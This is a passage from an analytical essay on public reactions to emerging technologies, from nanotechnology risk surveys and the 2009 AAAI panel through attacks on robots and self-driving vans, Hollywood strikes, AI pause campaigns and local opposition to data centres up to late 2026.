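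A later survey found that nanotechnology scientists, who had expected the public to panic, were somewhat more worried than the public about the technology's physical dangers. More than 30 per cent of the scientists worried about effects on health, against 20 per cent of the public, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*. For new kinds of pollution, the figures were 20 and 15 per cent. The public worried more than the scientists about privacy and jobs.

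### The revolt that hardly came

No supermarkets removed nanotechnology products from their shelves, and no bloc of governments imposed a moratorium on the technology. There was some opposition. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, noted that Berkeley, California, began to regulate nanomaterials in 2006. French protesters disrupted a series of official public debates in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 a Mexican group that admired Kaczynski injured two academics near Mexico City with a parcel bomb, and gave the dangers of nanotechnology as a reason.

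The early debate and the safety rules may have helped limit the backlash against nanotechnology. A 2009 EU law made cosmetics companies list their nanoparticles, much as the academies had asked. But most people also never had to form an opinion. The products were things like stain-resistant trousers, whose benefit customers could see, and there was no scandal comparable to BSE. Nanotechnology was also hard to rebel against because it was a funding category. Jones, a British physicist who worked in the field, came to think it was less a single science than a political project that had brought many kinds of research together under one name, and that its prominence was perhaps already fading.

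The self-replicating machines that people had warned about were never built. The nanotechnology case is therefore evidence of how people react to warnings about a frightening technology while they are using a harmless one. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react if the frightening technology existed.

### Kahan's experiment

Surveys had found that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it more than others did, and many commentators concluded that the public would warm to it as knowledge spread. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how values affect beliefs about risk, thought they had reversed cause and effect. He said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new inventions before others do.

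Kahan and his colleagues tested this in December 2006 on 1,862 Americans from a standing online panel. They published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), by Braman, Kahan and colleagues, gives a fuller account. About 1,500 people read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. Another 350 or so also read, in random order, a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on its possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in particles. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were slightly or much greater, on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

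The researchers measured each person's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist (markets and individuals should be left alone) to communitarian (the group's needs come first). If information simply won people over, those who had known little should have become more favourable. If people interpreted it through their values, hierarchical and individualist people should have become more favourable, and egalitarian and communitarian people less so.

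| Average score (4 = benefits much greater) | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarian | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Individualist | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarian | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Both hierarchical and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The average hardly moved, but the groups' views diverged. People who were both hierarchical and individualist began slightly less favourable than those who were both egalitarian and communitarian, but ended 0.24 points more favourable.

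Existing knowledge of nanotechnology was a poor explanation for approval of it. Among people who read only the definition, 81 per cent of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47 per cent of the rest. But the knowledgeable were also less worried about mad cow disease, private guns, pornography and gay marriage, and knowing about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those worries.

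However, the effects are small, and the statistics are weaker than the paper's confident language suggests. The 350 informed subjects were divided among four combinations of values, with an average of fewer than 90 people in each. The split between hierarchical and egalitarian people met only a lenient standard of significance. The gap between Black and white respondents grew from 0.35 to 0.74 points, even more than the largest gap in the table, and the theory accounts for this only indirectly, through the correlation between race and values. Republicans and Democrats moved apart a little, but not enough to rule out chance.

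### From familiarity to polarisation

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that people form opinions about a technology almost at once. Some 80 per cent of the subjects had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks or its benefits were greater. While a technology is obscure, these first reactions have little to do with people's values. As people learn more, each group notices the facts that suit its view of business and government, then takes its lead from others who share its values, so the division grows. Outside a laboratory, people also choose their own news, which should widen the gap. A technology may therefore look uncontroversial in early polls and divide the public later without any new evidence of danger.

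A second experiment attributed the arguments to invented experts. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When they saw experts like themselves on both sides, their opinions converged. Kahan and Rejeski therefore thought polarisation could be avoided, but warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM crops.

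Their advice on presentation was less encouraging. In a third experiment, they described companies making money from nanotechnology that cleans up pollution, hoping the idea would appeal to both camps, but it didn't bring the camps together. Telling people that nanotechnology could protect them from something alarming, such as arsenic in their water or a biological attack, made them think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

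Nanotechnology never became familiar enough to test the forecast properly. GM food was a better test, and Kahan's later data went against the comparison he had drawn. In 2013 he wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, that GM food was not dividing Americans along cultural lines, even though they had been eating it for well over a decade. Two years later he wrote on the group's website that ordinary Americans had no opinions about GM foods and "just eat them in humongous quantities".

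So using a product every day is not enough to polarise people. They probably also have to hear that people like them have taken a side in a dispute about it. This makes it much harder to predict when polarisation will happen, because the timing depends on when politicians and campaigners take up the issue as well as on how fast the technology spreads.

### The fear of public fear

Many experts had expected a revolt against nanotechnology, and Arie Rip, a philosopher of science at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, looked for the reason in their own beliefs. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he described several "folk theories", general beliefs that people draw from experience and don't check systematically, but use to decide what to do.

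One was the belief that the public welcomes a new technology at first and then turns against it. Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnology researcher, had told the US Congress in 2003 that GM food had gone from "wow" to "yuck", and that this was a powerful lesson for her own field. Rip replied, as summarised in the blog post *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), that genetic engineering had critics from the start and that public unease went back well into the 1970s. GM food had no initial period of public enthusiasm, so it was not evidence for the pattern.

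Another folk theory was that the public was frightened. Rip found that much of the talk about public fear came from nanotechnologists and the people around them, and he called their fear of public fear "nanophobia-phobia". His best example, according to the physicist Richard Jones in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, was the widespread dread of what a film of the novel *Prey* would do. No such film appeared. Few people had read the book, and more of them finished it feeling positive about nanotechnology than negative. Rip had seen something similar when he studied chemists in 1982. They liked chemistry more than the public did, but they greatly overestimated how much the public disliked it.

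This is a good reason to discount a forecast of backlash that rests only on agreement among insiders. If they have all heard the same story about GM food, their opinions are not independent evidence. Yudkowsky's forecast of panic over AI had a similar weakness, since he offered no measurements of public opinion.

GM companies had underestimated public hostility only a few years earlier and lost most of the European market as a result, so Rip's argument doesn't show that experts always exaggerate it. People in nanotechnology then overcorrected for the companies' mistake. The anthropologist Chris Toumey argued in *Narratives for Nanotech* that people pick whichever past technology matches what they already think is essential about the new one, so the choice of precedent can determine the forecast before anyone has studied public opinion. Someone who compared nanotechnology to the mobile phone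 instead of the modified soybean would have given Congress a much more optimistic forecast, with about as much evidence.

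## Researchers' caution about public alarm, and the first surveys, 2009 to 2022

AI researchers worried about public fear of AI. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that the field would have to make some kind of statement "sooner or later", because believers in the singularity and people who feared intelligent machines were both getting louder. He compared the believers' ideas to the Rapture, the sudden ascent to heaven that some Christians expect.

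### The Asilomar panel of 2009

AAAI lists 25 panel members, 19 of whom met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975, after halting some of their own experiments, and agreed on rules that let genetic engineering continue. The AI panel's task, under its terms of reference, was to sort the myths from the "potential realities" in public anxieties.

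*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the panel's findings that August. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, had chaired the panel with Horvitz. They wrote that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on utopia or catastrophe, and that both frightened people because they involved radical change, often with a loss of control. Most of the panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The group that dealt with these fears recommended telling people that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to problems people could work on now.

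Other panelists worried about privacy, computer viruses that learn, and who should pay when an autonomous system does harm. Some asked what a criminal could do with software that imitates a human voice. The panel also wanted more research on checking how complex systems behave, so it was not telling the public that all was well.

Its advice on reassurance is harder to defend. The interim report mentions the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable but hardly explains them, beyond observing that progress in AI had been somewhat disappointing. The panel was also less united than the advice implied. David McAllester chaired the group that recommended the reassurance, yet *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports him saying that computers would definitely outthink people eventually, and could do so within a couple of decades.

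In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, "too alarmist". By 2014, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear properly.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, gave the New York Times a better reason for talking to the public early. He said that if scientists waited too long, the sides would become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. The same precedent had misled the nanotechnologists, but Berg used it to argue for a conversation with the public, while the panel's advice was closer to a lecture. The effort to calm people first led to a front-page article about scientists who feared that machines might outsmart humans.

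Bill Hibbard, who had called for a mass movement in 2003, wanted a public debate. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) agreed with the experts that films like *The Terminator* were unrealistic, but he thought children already born would probably live to see machines much more intelligent than people. Even if these machines obeyed their owners, they could cause mass unemployment and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. He also feared that the rich could buy larger minds and use them to get richer, until nobody else could catch up. He wanted people to negotiate over the future they would live in, and he thought reassurance gave them no reason to start.

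### Ridicule or hostility?

People who took superintelligence seriously also disagreed about publicity. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. In 2010 their immediate problem was that hardly anyone believed them.

A graduate student in mathematics argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that speakers who lack credibility do harm, because people who hear an implausible claim from a campaigner against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) will think less of the whole subject. The student knew clever people who had reacted to Yudkowsky in this way, especially to remarks suggesting that almost nobody else could do his work. The student concluded that donations to the Singularity Institute probably increased existential risk, and urged donors to hold back until its staff were more careful. Carl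 Shulman, who worked with the institute, thought its effect on the cause was positive overall. In 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute, though the concern was legitimate.

The mechanism is plausible, but the only evidence was the student's impression of people met during graduate school. The student worried about losing mathematicians, who might have done useful research, and nobody in the discussion seems to have expected the wider public to react.

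In July 2011 another member, a German with a background in psychology, argued in *Self-improving AGI* that talking openly about AGI was harmless only because outsiders took it for science fiction. Once robots and simpler AIs were everywhere, people would see that AGI was possible and might respond with serious violence. The member preferred "apathy over antagonism" and proposed a half-secret international project, like the physics laboratory CERN, that would pretend to be building something only about as clever as a human. The member thought it better not to ask voters about the real plan, because they would never consent to it.

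Others on the forum answered that secrecy would make an accident more likely, because fewer people could check the code for mistakes and secret teams couldn't warn one another about dangerous designs. A project caught lying about its aims would also lose whatever trust it had. One commenter pointed out that the post would be a liability to any project its author joined. Readers gave the post a score barely above zero, which annoyed its author.

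A few commenters thought public hostility to AI could be useful. "I think, mostly, the anti-AI crazies are on our side," one wrote. Another agreed that they were a "net benefit", since political pressure would slow down careless groups and make developers add safety features before anyone complained. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had expected in 2001 that public panic would hurt the careful projects along with the rest. The commenters assumed that an unfriendly AI would be so much worse than no AI that almost any delay was welcome.

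However, public pressure does not reliably make a product safer. British supermarkets responded to the campaign against genetically modified food by withdrawing it, and had no reason to ask which modified foods were safest. Such indiscriminate pressure on AI is valuable if the main danger is the speed of development, but much less valuable if careful developers are easier to embarrass than careless ones.

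The German author judged in the post that publicity was harmless for the moment and suggested reconsidering in "perhaps a decade or so", which is about when the public began to pay attention.

### An award for Luddites

By 2015 the warnings were coming from well-known people. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said that AI might end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had compared developing it to "summoning the demon". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, responded by nominating them for its annual Luddite Award.

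ITIF (2015) presented its ten nominees as cases of "neo-Luddism in action". They included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, states that had banned red-light cameras, and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labels. On 19 January 2016 the foundation announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won, with 27 per cent of an online public vote. According to ITIF (2016), its president, Robert Atkinson, did not think Musk or Hawking was a Luddite. He called them pioneers who had nonetheless given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse, and admitted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk.

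So by the judges' own account, the winners of the Luddite Award were not Luddites. Atkinson's real complaint was that talk of doom would scare politicians and the public into supporting less research and adopting less AI. Like Yudkowsky, he expected fear to produce bad policy, but he thought the fear was unfounded.

Investment in AI instead grew enormously over the following years, while the warnings continued. Some people went into the field because of the warnings, and OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded in December 2015, gave the danger as one of its reasons for existing. Atkinson seems not to have considered that warning people about a powerful technology also tells them how powerful it is.

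### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked in 2018 whether anyone was using doubts about superintelligence for political ends. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves another purpose. His model for the second was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies made regulation seem premature by repeating that the science was unsettled, without needing to prove that smoking was safe.

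Baum found little of this in AI. Nobody was paying for advertisements against the idea of superintelligence, and most sceptics argued politely in journals. A survey of 45 projects to build AGI had found only two that dismissed the risks. But he thought some academics might be protecting their field's reputation and funding. AI had lost funding over exaggerated promises before, most famously in 1973, when a critical report led the British government's research council to cut its support sharply. Researchers who remembered that had a reason to play down superintelligence, even if they had no opinion on whether it was dangerous.

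He expected the tobacco strategy to work unusually well for AI if companies adopted it. Outside scientists had studied the effects of smoking, but many of the people best able to judge a superintelligence would work for the firms building it. Nobody could settle the question by experiment beforehand, and some of the companies, such as Facebook and Google, also controlled much of what people read.

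Baum also mentioned the possibility that companies would express concern themselves, to look responsible and escape regulation. This was closer to what happened, at least in public. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Baum's distinction doesn't help much in judging whether they meant it, because it is as hard to tell why someone expresses worry as why someone expresses scepticism.

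Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was less cautious about motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he compared the sceptics to people who deny climate change and gave the Asilomar panel as an example. He collected the names that sceptics had called people like him, among them "luddite", "technophobic" and "crypto-religious". He also sorted their objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. One objection he filed under bias was "Keep it Quiet", which he had met himself. After he co-wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the authors to say that such publications might harm the field's funding.

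That story is good evidence that fear of public alarm influenced what some researchers wanted published. Yampolskiy's broader case is weaker. He argued that AI researchers are often the wrong experts on safety, just as someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put emergency exits. But people mostly become AI safety researchers because they are already worried, so a consensus among them is weaker evidence than a consensus among climate scientists. He allowed that doubt about superintelligence was more reasonable than doubt about existing systems, since nobody could yet test a superintelligence. The word "denialist", much like "Luddite", also lets a writer explain why opponents are wrong before showing that they are.

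### What the first surveys found

All these people were arguing about public opinion, which they had hardly measured. The first large surveys came from the Eurobarometer, which had earlier recorded Europeans' opposition to genetically modified food. Its interviewers questioned about 27,000 people face to face in each of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell from 70 per cent in 2012 to 64 per cent in 2014 and 61 per cent in 2017. Part of the second fall may be due to a change in wording, because the 2017 question asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" together. About seven in ten people in each round agreed that robots steal jobs, so many must have both liked robots and expected them to put people out of work. In 2012, 60 per cent wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled.

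In every round, about nine in ten respondents agreed that robots required careful management. This result is the most quoted but probably the least informative, because few people would disagree and the question left out who should manage robots and what they should forbid. It does count against the belief that the public would accept AI with no rules at all, which Hibbard had called politically impossible.

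Horvitz, who had organised the panel in 2009, later checked press coverage for the alarm that had worried him. He and Ethan Fast of Stanford took New York Times articles from 1986 to mid-2016 and paid people online to rate the paragraphs that mentioned AI. They reported in 2017 that coverage of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had been more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period. Worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs had become more common in recent years, but so had hopes for medicine and education.

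A newspaper's tone is an indirect measure of what its readers think, and New York Times readers are not typical Americans. Still, journalists were the people most likely to spread a panic, and their articles about AI were mostly optimistic.

In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 American adults about AI. YouGov drew the respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone may join, and matched them to the population by characteristics such as age and education. This method is weaker than the random sampling used by the Eurobarometer, but it allowed many more detailed questions.

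| Zhang and Dafoe's questions, June 2018 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | 41% | 22% |
| Developing high-level machine intelligence | 31% | 27% |

Most of the others were neutral or didn't know. High-level machine intelligence meant machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person does today, which is close to AGI. So there was less support for what the early forecasters had worried about than for AI in general. Support for developing AI was 57 per cent among college graduates, against 29 per cent among people with no more than a high school education. It was also higher among men than women, and among the rich than the poor. As in Europe, a large majority (82 per cent) wanted AI to be carefully managed.

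More surprisingly, the typical respondent thought there was a 54 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, much sooner than most AI researchers then expected. Respondents were also more likely to expect its effect to be bad than good. Thirty-four per cent expected it to be bad, including 12 per cent who thought it would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and only 26 per cent expected it to be good.

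Taken literally, the 12 per cent figure means that about 30 million American adults thought AI might well destroy humanity, and many of them must have expected it within ten years. There were no marches, so either they did not really believe it or they believed it the way people believe in an eventual earthquake. Some probably had no view until YouGov asked for one, much as Kahan's subjects had opinions on nanotechnology when they had barely heard of it. Yudkowsky had feared that public disapproval would take the form of panic. By 2018 disapproval was fairly common, but the issue mattered very little to most people and had no noticeable effect on politics. Later surveys found that people were more worried.

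### Attacks on robots and self-driving cars

A few people did act. In the summer of 2015, someone in Philadelphia tore apart hitchBOT, a talking robot with a bucket for a body that two Canadian researchers had sent hitchhiking across the United States. It had crossed Canada safely. The public overwhelmingly sided with the robot, and well-wishers offered to help rebuild it.

In 2017 an animal shelter in San Francisco hired a security robot to patrol the pavements around its building, partly because of crime that it linked to homeless people camping nearby. The shelter said that within a week someone had thrown a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The quarrel was about who could use the pavement, although this attack looks more political than the one on hitchBOT. The city told the shelter to keep the robot off the pavement or get a permit.

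The most serious attacks took place in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo, Google's sister company, was testing self-driving vans. The Arizona Republic reported in December 2018 that police had recorded 21 incidents in about two years. People threw rocks at the vans, slashed a tyre and tried to force them off the road, and one man pointed a revolver at the employee behind the wheel. A couple who had confronted the vans said one had nearly hit their young son. In March 2018 an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in nearby Tempe. The American Automobile Association found that spring that 73 per cent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 per cent a few months earlier.

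The attacks stayed local and nobody organised them, even though there was widespread fear, a well-known death, and a machine on the street that anyone could attack. De Garis's scenario needed little more than that for public opinion to turn. Uber gave up testing in Arizona. Waymo carried on and mostly avoided pressing charges, which kept the attackers from becoming well known.

One reason may be that the attackers had little in common. The framework knitters had shared a trade, an employer's price list and demands that the employer could have met. A parent in Chandler wanted the vans off one street, and whoever sabotaged the security robot seems to have wanted the shelter to leave homeless people alone. Taxi and lorry drivers had the most to lose from self-driving cars, but they still had their jobs, and the test vans mostly carried an employee in the driving seat. The machines were also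 easy to avoid, since a person who was afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2018 could take any other car.

### The safety community reconsiders, December 2022

Throughout this period, people who worried that AI could cause human extinction seldom tried to turn mild public unease into pressure for delay. Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, thought that was a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described something close to a taboo on the idea. Her colleagues were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She suspected that the phrase made them think of terrorism, though it could equally mean agreeing on safety rules between laboratories or moving money to other research. Some who loved technology also found it painful to side with the Luddites, even superficially. Grace quoted the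 safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that calls for regulation would make AI researchers see people like him as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever."

Grace replied that societies often slow down valuable technologies, and her examples included nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. She also doubted that the public was hard to convince of the danger. She had discussed it with many Uber drivers without any trouble, and a make-up artist had ranted about it unprompted. Her evidence was anecdotal, but Zhang and Dafoe's figures are consistent with her view. They also suggest that people can agree AI may be disastrous without acting on that belief, a difficulty she did not address.

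Four days later Matthew Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, discussed digital artists who were already campaigning against AI. That month they had staged a mass protest against AI-made pictures on ArtStation, a website where artists show their work, and some were raising money for a lobbyist. Barnett sympathised with Grace's argument for delay, but he warned people worried about extinction against adopting the artists' policies merely because they might slow AI down. The artists wanted limits on the data companies could use for training. He thought such limits might do little about the dangerous parts of AI while depriving safety researchers of useful material. For example, he said an AI that could learn only from works out of copyright might talk like someone from 95 years ago. He also thought bad rules might be hard to replace. He made an exception in case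 very powerful AI was less than five years away, because there might then be no time for anything better.

Some of the replies took the artists' side. One commenter pointed out that any law that made AI less profitable would slow the risky research too, and asked why it should hurt safety work more. Another said Barnett had misunderstood the artists' demands. As far as this commenter knew, the artists wanted companies to get permission before training on their pictures, or to pay for them, as the music industry already expected, and were not asking for a ban. The commenter disliked the insult in Barnett's title but was willing to reclaim the word "Luddite", as long as nobody took it to mean a blanket fear of technology.

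## Strikes, pause campaigns, data centre protests and violence since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before artists filled ArtStation with protest pictures. Within months, writers, teachers and AI researchers had their own objections. The people who opposed AI over the next four years had very different complaints and mostly organised separately.

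### Writers, actors and artists

The Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023. The main dispute was over pay as the industry moved to streaming, but the writers also wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. They feared that a studio would use AI to write a bad first draft and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. The studios first offered an annual meeting to discuss new technology. After 148 days, the studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer, that they would tell writers when any material they supplied came from AI, and that they would not make writers use it. A writer may still use AI if the studio consents. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on scripts.

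The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, with about 160,000 members, was on strike from July to November 2023. Its chief negotiator said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans for ever. The studios denied it. Under the new contract, a studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital copy and has to pay for using it. If a studio uses a wholly synthetic performer, it only has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, which led some members to campaign against the deal. Video game performers later went on strike for almost eleven months, mainly over AI.

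These strikes resemble the framework knitters' campaign of 1811 more closely than any other recent opposition to AI does. Like the knitters, the writers had a trade, a price list and a small group of employers who could meet their demands, and they objected to particular uses of a machine. But the writers also had a lawful union, which Parliament had denied the knitters, so they did not need to break machines.

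Illustrators and novelists mostly work freelance, and American competition law generally stops freelancers from bargaining together over rates. Many sued instead. Three artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, and well-known novelists and The New York Times sued OpenAI later that year. The biggest payment so far came from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, after downloading pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors were compensated for how Anthropic got the books but gained no general right to keep their work out of training. Some publishers have since sold licences to AI companies, which gives them a stake in the industry's success.

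### Campaigns to pause or ban superintelligence

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI. No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

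A week after the letter, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computer clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every advanced chip sold. Hibbard had suggested chip controls to him twenty years earlier. Yudkowsky was now trying to make the public disapprove of AI, though he had once expected such disapproval to do harm. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

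Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its members want a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. They lobby politicians and hold lawful protests, which in the early years usually drew a few dozen people or fewer. StopAI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 one of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Around the same time, two men fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop if the other AI companies did.

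The widest coalition formed that October around a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Over 100,000 people signed within days, including Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The condition about public support is close to what Hibbard had asked for in 2003, when hardly anyone on his mailing list agreed with him.

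The pause campaigns have made human extinction from AI a subject that ministers and journalists discuss without embarrassment. They have not won a pause anywhere, and AI has meanwhile advanced very quickly.

### Residents against data centres

The most successful opponents have been people who live near data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists complaints about the centres' demand for water, electricity and large amounts of land, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. NY Renews (2026), a coalition of campaign groups in New York, adds air pollution and a threat to jobs.

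The complaint about bills has some support. PJM runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 states, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one capacity auction to data centres. Households pay part of that. In other places the main complaint was pollution. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis with a long history of industrial pollution, fought the gas turbines that Musk's company xAI ran nearby. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes a campaign that Black environmental organisers had run for years before it reached national politics.

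By the spring of 2026, 833 groups in 49 US states opposed data centres, twice as many as at the end of 2025, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026). They collect signatures, fill council meetings and ask officials to reject projects, change zoning or impose a moratorium.

Two organisations count the results differently. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have delayed as well as those they have stopped. Its *Q1 2026* gives figures for the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports those for the second. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only projects that have stopped. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) report its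 figures.

| Period | Counted by | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Relae | Stopped | 7 | not given |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

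The larger numbers therefore call for caution. A delayed project may open a year late, and developers often propose more sites than they intend to build. Data Center Watch also described the first quarter as a lasting change, but its count fell by 40 per cent in the second. Relae's count is smaller but more reliable. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and ended four others with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the remaining five.

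A refusal does not always end a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water it would use. The developer then pursued the site outside the city's control, with a cooling system that would need much less water. This was a partial win for residents who cared most about water, but not for those who wanted no data centre.

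Voters have been at least as hostile as councils. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and seven milder measures. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain large developments.

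Those are remarkable margins, but a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry, so the 40 results out of 41 are better evidence of opinion in these towns than in the country. Nine of the 40 were on non-binding questions. Still, AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) described the votes as showing a groundswell of anger that cut across political divides. Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that state and local governments had also begun adopting restrictions before any developer had proposed a project.

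### New York's moratorium

On 14 July 2026 Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, signed an order imposing the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. She issued it instead of signing a broader bill that the state's legislature had passed in June. Hochul was running for re-election and had earlier said that towns should decide. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it.

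Under the order, state officials stop issuing environmental permits for up to a year while they write rules on electricity prices, the grid, water and noise. According to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, the pause covers new or expanded centres able to use at least 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete and facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Towns can still issue their own permits.

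New York had four such centres and applications for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The state is a small part of the industry. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, about a seventeenth of Virginia's total. A developer who wants to train a large model can build elsewhere, so the order matters mostly if other states copy it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought they might because he saw opposition in rural and urban areas and among supporters of both parties.

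Campaigners were pleased but wanted more. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group called the order "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents". Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, had proposed a three-year pause. Some of the angriest criticism came from unions. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, whose members build data centres, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs".

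Opposition has not stopped the data centre building boom. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, a news article drawing on findings by the property firm CBRE, described record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main American markets vacant. Local approval had also become a constraint on where companies could build, along with electricity and fibre-optic connections. In October Bousquin (2026), in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*, found the largest technology companies still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites despite state restrictions. Opponents have raised the cost of building and pushed some projects to other locations. Since demand exceeds capacity, they may also have slightly slowed construction overall, though nobody has measured by how much.

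### Refusal at school and at work

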